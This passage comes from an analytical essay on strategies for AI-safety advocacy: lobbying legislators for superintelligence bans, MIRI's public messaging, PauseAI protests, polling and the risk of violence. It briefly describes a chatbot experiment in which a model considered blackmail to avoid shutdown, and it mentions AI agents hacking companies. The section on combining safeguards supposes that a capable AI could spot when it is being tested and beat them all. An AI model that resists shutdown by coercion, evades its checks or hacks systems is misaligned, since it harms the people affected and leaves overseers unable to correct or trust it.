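The assessors compared ControlAI's campaign with eight others and found that it was among the fastest at recruiting parliamentarians. Zero Hour, a campaign for a climate and nature law, gained about 45 parliamentarians a year, roughly half ControlAI's pace. But the People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on leaving the EU, signed up 87 MPs in a year, while ControlAI had around 46 MPs after 16 months. The assessors fairly point out that the People's Pledge had sympathetic newspapers and majority support in polls from the start.

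They also say that ControlAI reached 8.9% of all parliamentarians, compared with the 6.8% of local councillors who signed a Palestine Solidarity Campaign pledge. The 8.9% figure appears to divide all 125 signatories by the membership of Westminster alone. Counting only the 93 signatories who sit in Westminster lowers it to about 6.6%.

A better comparison for the next stage is the Big Ask, Friends of the Earth's campaign for a climate law. It launched in May 2005, and 412 MPs eventually signed a motion supporting it. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the launch, and it became law in 2008. But around 200,000 people had written to their MPs, and more than 100 organizations had joined the coalition. ControlAI had briefings and a growing mailing list, but no public movement of that size.

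ControlAI's critics can also ask whether backbenchers are the right audience. According to the same assessment, AI companies and their allies had at least 530 recorded meetings with British ministers about AI between late 2024 and the end of 2025, while ControlAI had about one. The comparison is uneven, since ControlAI was mostly trying to meet legislators. But it gives some support to Charbel's view of where power lies, because companies with plenty of money for lobbying spend a lot of their effort on ministers.

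### From signatures to bills

ControlAI counts two House of Lords debates among its results. In those debates, held in January 2026, peers went beyond the campaign statement. In Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026), one peer asked the government to recognize an extinction threat, prevent superintelligence in Britain and champion an international prohibition. In Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026), another said he was "no Luddite" and praised the government's AI work before warning of "huge risks" from superintelligence.

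In March Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, proposed with ControlAI's help an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency, such as a threat to critical infrastructure or a risk of large-scale loss of life. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. At the end of November the government still had not passed the bill, and it announced a different amendment, about whether the new rules should cover government services.

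Sobel asked for much more on September 8, when he introduced ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The bill would ban AI systems with the power to endanger British security, including by making human authorities "ineffective," according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Developers could face prison, regulators would monitor precursor technologies, and the government would have to seek a global ban. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to support the bill, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). Several of them, including John McDonnell and the former head of the civil service Robin Butler, had also signed the milder campaign statement, so at least some supporters were willing to move from regulation to a ban.

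The government, however, called the bill the wrong approach, though Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that it was exploring narrower national-security measures. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, later said Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because the country lacked the energy and data centers to build it and copyright law made training frontier models illegal. A lawyer quoted by Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, said Narayan was overstating the law. Copyright holders can sue a developer who copies their work without permission, but developers can still train on material they own or license.

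Parliament had scheduled the bill's second reading for November 13. Private members' bills very rarely pass without government support, and this one had not become law by early December.

The letter may have had more success with its other request, that Burnham use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek an international agreement. On November 30 he promised to put AI at the top of the agenda and to seek a "Manchester Compact" based on human control, openness about risks and independent checks. He also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He did not propose banning superintelligence. His office attributed his alarm to conversations with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI labs, so the episode supports the case for inside access at least as much as the case for briefing legislators. A recent cyberattack on a government department had also made the subject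 more urgent.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill on September 23. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a ban on superintelligence, a pause in advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place, and up to 20 years in prison for violators. It defines superintelligence to include AI that only matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Reason magazine argued in November that the bill would criminalize AI that already exists, which is a fair worry given how broad the definition is.

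Congress has not passed the act. Pinsent Masons judged it unlikely to advance because the Trump administration and the Republican majority favored AI development. Its sponsors also wanted Democratic presidential hopefuls to adopt it as a priority, according to *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026). This strategy may bring the issue more attention, but it could also make superintelligence a partisan subject, which ControlAI's cross-party coalition in Britain has so far avoided. ControlAI says it works with legislators abroad on similar bans, but there is no public evidence that its briefings produced the Sanders bill.

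ControlAI's campaign has grown fastest in Canada. Ishual (2026), in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, reports that by late November one staff member had briefed more than 135 of about 428 federal lawmakers, and that over 40 parliamentarians publicly supported the Canadian statement. That is fewer supporters per briefing than in Britain, but ControlAI only made the statement public in June. The number of British supporters was still given as "more than 125" at the end of July, so recruitment there may have slowed as the campaign turned to legislation. According to ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, the group has briefed more than 400 lawmakers across Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States.

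### A ban or something that can pass?

Charbel thinks that campaigners for a moratorium neglect more modest requests, such as transparency rules and mandatory incident reporting, which have a serious chance of becoming law and would be better than nothing. ControlAI answers that only preventing superintelligence removes the danger, and that a government could pass every such measure and still let a company build it.

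This reflects a technical disagreement about whether combining imperfect safeguards makes failure much less likely. Suppose five safeguards each miss a dangerous system one time in five. If they fail independently, all five will miss it only about once in 3,000 cases. But a very capable AI might beat them all with the same skill, such as planning far ahead or recognizing when people are testing it. The chance of failure would then stay near one in five, even with all five safeguards.

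Charbel accepts this problem but thinks laws are less prone to it than technical safeguards, since an audit requirement and a liability rule tend to fail for different reasons. He also hopes that one safeguard will detect an AI misbehaving and so create the political will for stronger measures, though this depends on detecting it while people can still respond.

Legislators can support more than one measure. Sobel proposed emergency shutdown powers in March and a ban in September. But a government may accept the smaller measure as a substitute for the larger one, so advocates should probably decide beforehand which modest rules would make a later ban easier. Incident reporting is a good candidate because it would give legislators evidence they now get mostly when companies choose to disclose it.

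### Does extinction talk crowd out present harms?

Many AI ethics scholars object to raising extinction risk with policymakers at all. When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that regulators should concentrate on harms companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power. They worry that talk of a hypothetical catastrophe takes up time officials could spend on discrimination or surveillance, and flatters companies by making their products sound almost godlike. In Britain, Breese describes legislators as still torn between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with harms such as AI's effects on mental health.

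Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three preregistered survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants from the United States and Britain, they showed participants news headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits, then asked how worried they were about various risks. The headlines about catastrophic risks increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms, and participants overall remained much more worried about present harms.

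This is good evidence against the idea that ordinary people have a fixed supply of worry about AI. But Hoes and Gilardi tested the public, not policymakers, and participants didn't have to give up anything to read a headline. A minister can worry about both superintelligence and biased hiring software, but she can't spend the same hour on both.

The evidence from governments is mixed. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would concentrate on serious security risks and not focus on bias, which is close to what the ethics scholars feared. But present harms have remained a priority elsewhere. Charbel reports that in some countries, officials working on AI give child safety more attention than anything else. He attributes this mainly to public concern, since experts had not made it their top priority.

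## The case for persuading the public

Advocates of public outreach doubt that legislators, even well-briefed ones, will take on the AI companies without popular support.

### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI spent most of its history addressing people who might do technical work. It set out in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, and turned to making such AI safe about three years later. By the end of 2020 its leaders thought their latest research program had "largely failed."

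MIRI (2024) explained why it was putting policy and communications ahead of research. It thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed before someone built superintelligence, and the public and officials had taken the danger more seriously than it expected. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs, and his article was the magazine's most-read page for a week. Later that year Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, opened a forum by asking guests for their probability of doomsday. MIRI still thought its new plan was very unlikely to work, but it thought every alternative was even less likely to.

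One staff member, Lisa Thiergart, dissented. She wanted MIRI to produce technical research for government science advisers, regulators and lab decision makers, and expected influencing labs to achieve more than regulation over the next one to three years. Nearly three years later, no government has enacted the halt MIRI wants, so her caution about regulation looks justified so far.

In its communications strategy that May, MIRI (2024) put policymakers and their staff first because they can order a halt. Many of them can't check technical claims, so MIRI also wants to reach the advisers they trust, particularly those with national-security experience. It addresses the public because elected officials want to please voters. It also keeps talking to technical people, partly because they are best at finding mistakes in its argument.

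MIRI refuses to soften its message for any of these audiences. Legislators usually make laws by trading concessions, and MIRI expects that process to turn a halt into something useless. It thinks legislators will pass and enforce a strong enough law only if they understand that superintelligence would kill everyone, including their children. If MIRI is right, public pressure alone isn't enough, because a legislator who wants to please voters but doesn't believe the argument will look for a compromise.

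In September 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. They argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, whoever built it, and that governments must jointly prevent it. Clara Collier, reviewing the book in *Asterisk* magazine, objected that Yudkowsky had drawn the same conclusions in 2008, when he was imagining hand-coded AI rather than systems trained on human writing. MIRI's staff reply that the argument never depended on the design, because any sufficiently capable system would be very hard to make safe. Most readers of a popular book can't judge that dispute, which is a good reason for MIRI to keep testing its case on technical people.

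MIRI accepted that it might lose some invitations by being blunt, but it has still reached at least one powerful politician. Bernie Sanders met Soares and Yudkowsky at MIRI's offices in February 2026, according to Transformer, and introduced his bill to ban superintelligence seven months later. He already distrusted billionaires and big technology companies, so it is hard to know how much the meeting influenced him.

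### Protest groups

MIRI decided not to organize protests, which it thought others would do better. Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's US branch, had made the case for them in 2023, drawing on her experience in animal advocacy. The Humane League negotiates with food companies over animal welfare, but it also protests, and more radical groups break into farms at night to film the conditions. Companies make promises partly to avoid worse publicity. Elmore argued that AI companies similarly have little reason to accept outside testing until the public is angry enough for testing to improve their image.

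She also thinks that protesters are easier to understand than insiders. Most people find it odd that someone who believes a technology could kill everyone would help build it. "Pause AI" is short and hard to misread, and a pause would require companies to prove that their systems are safe before they continue.

PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, holds legal protests and trains volunteers to lobby. It wants a global pause, with an international agency deciding when development can resume. Stop AI, based in the San Francisco Bay Area, wants a permanent ban on superintelligence and uses civil disobedience. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and police have arrested several.

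PauseAI UK runs on about £100,000 a year. In August 2025 it published a letter in which more than 60 politicians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments, after the company released a model without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute to test. Google gave the institute early access to its next major model a couple of months later. PauseAI UK thinks the letter contributed, though the timing is the only public evidence of this.

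The protests have grown since 2023, when two people attended PauseAI UK's first one, according to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). About 300 people joined a London march in February 2026, half of them from Pull the Plug, a group concerned with AI's existing harms. On November 21 PauseAI drew around 1,000, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026), although the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı mentions only hundreds in *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*.

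PauseAI UK's organizers say that attendance has doubled roughly every seven months, and they imagine a march of a million people. At that rate, growing from 1,000 marchers to a million would take nearly six years, longer than many of the marchers think they have. The organizers are therefore counting on a serious but survivable AI disaster to bring people out much faster.

American protests specifically about superintelligence have stayed small. Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people joined the Stop the AI Race protest in San Francisco in March 2026. On September 17, nine days after Jacob Coxon's resignation made the risk of extinction from AI a national news story, about two dozen people attended another rally there, according to *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026).

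### Newspapers and paid videos

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit founded in 2021, tries to reach the public through established media. It places opinion articles in newspapers and magazines and holds events with scientists, journalists and politicians. In 2023, its founder, Otto Barten, and PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, argued together in *Time* for an AI pause.

The Observatory has also tested whether such coverage works. In surveys, it asked people to name the most likely causes of human extinction, showed them an article or video about AI, and then asked again. Many who had not mentioned AI at first did so afterward. An open question like this measures what people have in mind better than asking whether they agree that AI is dangerous. But participants answered just after seeing the article or video, so the result is weak evidence of what they would name a month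 later.

Other groups now pay online creators who already have large audiences. ControlAI's own YouTube videos got a total of just over 8,000 views across 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. One paid collaboration got 1.6 million, and a ControlAI-sponsored episode of the science show SciShow got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects to produce AI safety content. The Frame Fellowship supports creators for eight weeks and requires 60% of their output during that time to be about AI's effects on society.

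It is much less clear what those views achieve. Hank Green, the YouTube star behind SciShow, told the newspaper that he leans toward thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us." Creators also have an incentive to exaggerate. Drew Spartz, who runs a channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot considered blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did badly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder," based on a detail in Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views.

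### Agreement without priority

By autumn 2026, most Americans were telling pollsters they worried about AI. In the October poll that Ortutay and Sanders reported, 64% said it was developing too fast. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% favored independent safety standards and 73% were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, though people were much more worried about humans using AI to harm others.

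These majorities don't support everything advocates want. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. A politician who followed that poll might support inspections or limits on the pace of development, but would probably reject the shutdown MIRI proposes.

People outside the United States also tend to favor caution. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey in which 14,239 people in seven countries chose between pairs of imaginary regulatory proposals. They chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than ones that put innovation first. Well-paid, highly educated professionals and managers had a weaker preference for safety than everyone else, which is a modest argument for appealing beyond elites. But advocates of a worldwide halt need support in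 both the United States and China, and Americans had no clear preference between national and international regulation, while Chinese participants preferred national regulation.

The larger problem is still salience. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) lists the economy, healthcare and the Iran war as American voters' top priorities before the midterms. A voter who sincerely tells a pollster that AI threatens humanity's survival may still choose a candidate based on food prices.

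### Does talking about extinction work?

Some advocates conclude that they should talk to the public about something other than existential risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk. The messages covered jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

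This method only ranks messages against each other, so the message in last place might still persuade people. It also doesn't show what people would do afterwards. In Seismic's own focus groups, people cared deeply about losing their jobs but rarely connected this with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs could therefore be the most popular and still not lead many people to call their representatives.

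Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction messages fail partly because people avoid thinking about death and have never experienced anything similar. The 1983 film *The Day After* seems to be a counterexample, since it changed how Americans thought about nuclear war. They think it worked because viewers already knew about Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities. If they are right, warnings about AI should become more persuasive once AI has done something frightening.

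Focus groups in summer 2026 support this prediction. The research firm Engagious played scripts about AI risk to conservative and liberal men and women, who turned dials to show their reactions as they listened. In July the script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In August Engagious replaced these warnings with the story of the Hugging Face hack. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports a "sizable persuasive effect."

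Engagious published no figures for that effect and had changed other parts of the script, so the incident may not explain all of it. It also found in July that participants supported all six policies it tested, including incident reporting and a "kill switch," whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Advocates of modest rules may therefore not need to convince the public of the risk of extinction, but advocates of a halt probably do, since it is hard to see why anyone would otherwise accept the drawbacks.

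MIRI's more direct approach did well at Harvard in March 2026, with a much friendlier audience. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then answered objections from the physicist Greg Kestin and the audience. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares compare survey answers from 89 people before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or something similarly bad, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%.

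The median makes the change look larger than it was, because participants chose from broad ranges. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 didn't change their answer. Of the 15 people who knew a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. The participants had all chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93% of them already thought extinction risk should be a global priority. The speaker also co-wrote the study. The result is decent evidence that an hour of argument can raise interested newcomers' estimates, but we can't infer much from it about people who would never have come.

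None of these studies checked whether participants later took any action. The reaction to Coxon is better evidence of whether warnings lead people to act. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up with PauseAI UK within days. Coxon's warnings about extinction were blunt, the kind of message that had done worst in Seismic's test. But he was an insider giving up his job, and AI agents had recently been in the news for hacking companies. Signing up also takes little effort, and at most about 1,000 people came to the march two months later. Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* that Coxon hadn't told people what to do about the danger, though protest groups can at least offer them something to join.

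### The case against a movement

The policy writer Anton Leicht thinks building a popular movement would leave AI safety worse off. In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, he argues that useful policies change as the technology does, but movements unite around fixed demands and often treat a change of plan as betrayal. A movement formed to stop AI at the level of GPT-4 would already be obsolete. Road-safety campaigners can move from seatbelts to speed limits because everyone can count the deaths, but a fall in the risk of extinction would not be visible.

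Elmore answers that a movement should communicate what the public wants and leave the details to legislators. The demand for a "pause" has remained relevant through several generations of models. But such a general demand also lets a government pass a weak law and claim to have met it.

Leicht also expects other causes to take over the movement, because few people will march over a technical argument about losing control of AI. Organizers will instead recruit people angry about jobs, data centers or big technology companies, and those recruits will then decide what the movement asks for.

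On October 20, 2026, activists held a national walkout to "Freeze AI," and at OpenAI's headquarters they called for a freeze on rapid development and for regulation by Congress, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). The partners listed in Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* include Stop the AI Race as well as National Nurses United, the Women's March and the climate group Sunrise Movement. On December 5, Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug led hundreds of people through London to demand AI regulation and a halt to data center expansion.

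Some organizers welcome this. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI anyway and that the organized groups that take part will shape the result, so AI safety advocates can either join a coalition or leave the law to others. The walkout gives his view some support, because its partners adopted a demand for a freeze that would also slow work on superintelligence. A campaign that only wanted fewer data centers near people's homes would be much less useful to safety advocates.

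Leicht's third worry is that organized support will look fake. In July 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and Leicht thinks they did so partly because they believed the public opposition was genuine. If wealthy donors had visibly assembled that opposition, senators could have dismissed it.

Critics made this accusation from different political directions in September 2026. *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026) mocked the protests on a conservative legal blog. *I don't believe AI will kill us all* (Tenbarge, 2026) described a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic." Donors do pay for some of the videos and campaigns, so advocates can't simply deny it. They can point out that millions of Americans worry without being paid to, and that a network of pro-AI political committees has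 reported raising more than $75 million.

### Radical flanks and violence

Leicht's main fear is that people will blame respectable experts for what the movement's most extreme members do. A movement's most confrontational members can help its moderates as well as harm them, which social scientists call the radical flank effect.

In experiments published in 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg found that people became more supportive of a moderate animal-rights or climate group when another group in the same movement used radical tactics, because the moderates seemed reasonable by comparison. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed Britons before and after Just Stop Oil blocked a London motorway in 2022, and found that those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of the more moderate Friends of the Earth. Radical tactics may still reduce support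 for the protesters who use them, as Feinberg and Willer found in other experiments.

Leicht accepts that radicals can help, but only if people can easily tell them apart from moderates. He doubts that people can do this in AI safety, where the same donors may fund both groups. The two groups have also become less separate since he wrote. Soares spoke at the San Francisco protest in March 2026, although MIRI as an organization had decided not to invest in protest.

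On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's San Francisco home, an event unlike anything either study tested. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters and reportedly found a document with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord forum over about two years. PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment."

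The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed the attack on incendiary rhetoric from "doomers." But posting in a group's open forum doesn't make someone a member, and PauseAI can't choose who reads its arguments. Transformer suggests that organized, peaceful campaigning gives angry people a better outlet. That may be true in general, but this suspect had found such a group long before the attack.

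The attack did no obvious lasting damage to the cause. Five months later, most Americans were worried about AI and several lab leaders were calling for a slowdown. But polls can't show how many more people might have supported advocates without the attack, and a second one could be much worse.

### Is opinion splitting by party?

In 2023 Elmore said her nightmare for public advocacy was that Trump would announce he wanted to pause AI and his opponents would decide overnight that they didn't. A split has since appeared, but with liberals more worried than conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that between 2023 and September 2026 the share of liberals worried about this rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*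 (2026) found that 53% of Democrats, but only 29% of Republicans, considered AI's risks very serious.

Other results look more reassuring. Ortutay and Sanders found that worries about AI crossed party lines, and Lundgren and Tallberg found that left-right ideology didn't affect what people wanted from regulation. But Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment pooled seven countries and took place in December 2025, before the most alarming events of 2026. Even if Republicans and Democrats both want rules, one party may care about them much more than the other.

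Conservatives are about as worried as they were in 2023, while everyone else has become more worried, so the figures don't show a conservative backlash. One could still develop if Republican voters come to see a ban on superintelligence as Sanders's cause, because Trump already calls the danger a hoax. In the Engagious groups, conservatives distrusted "more regulation" as an idea but grudgingly accepted specific rules. Some conservative men worried that China would ignore any limits the United States set for itself, and most of them supported a binding international agreement.
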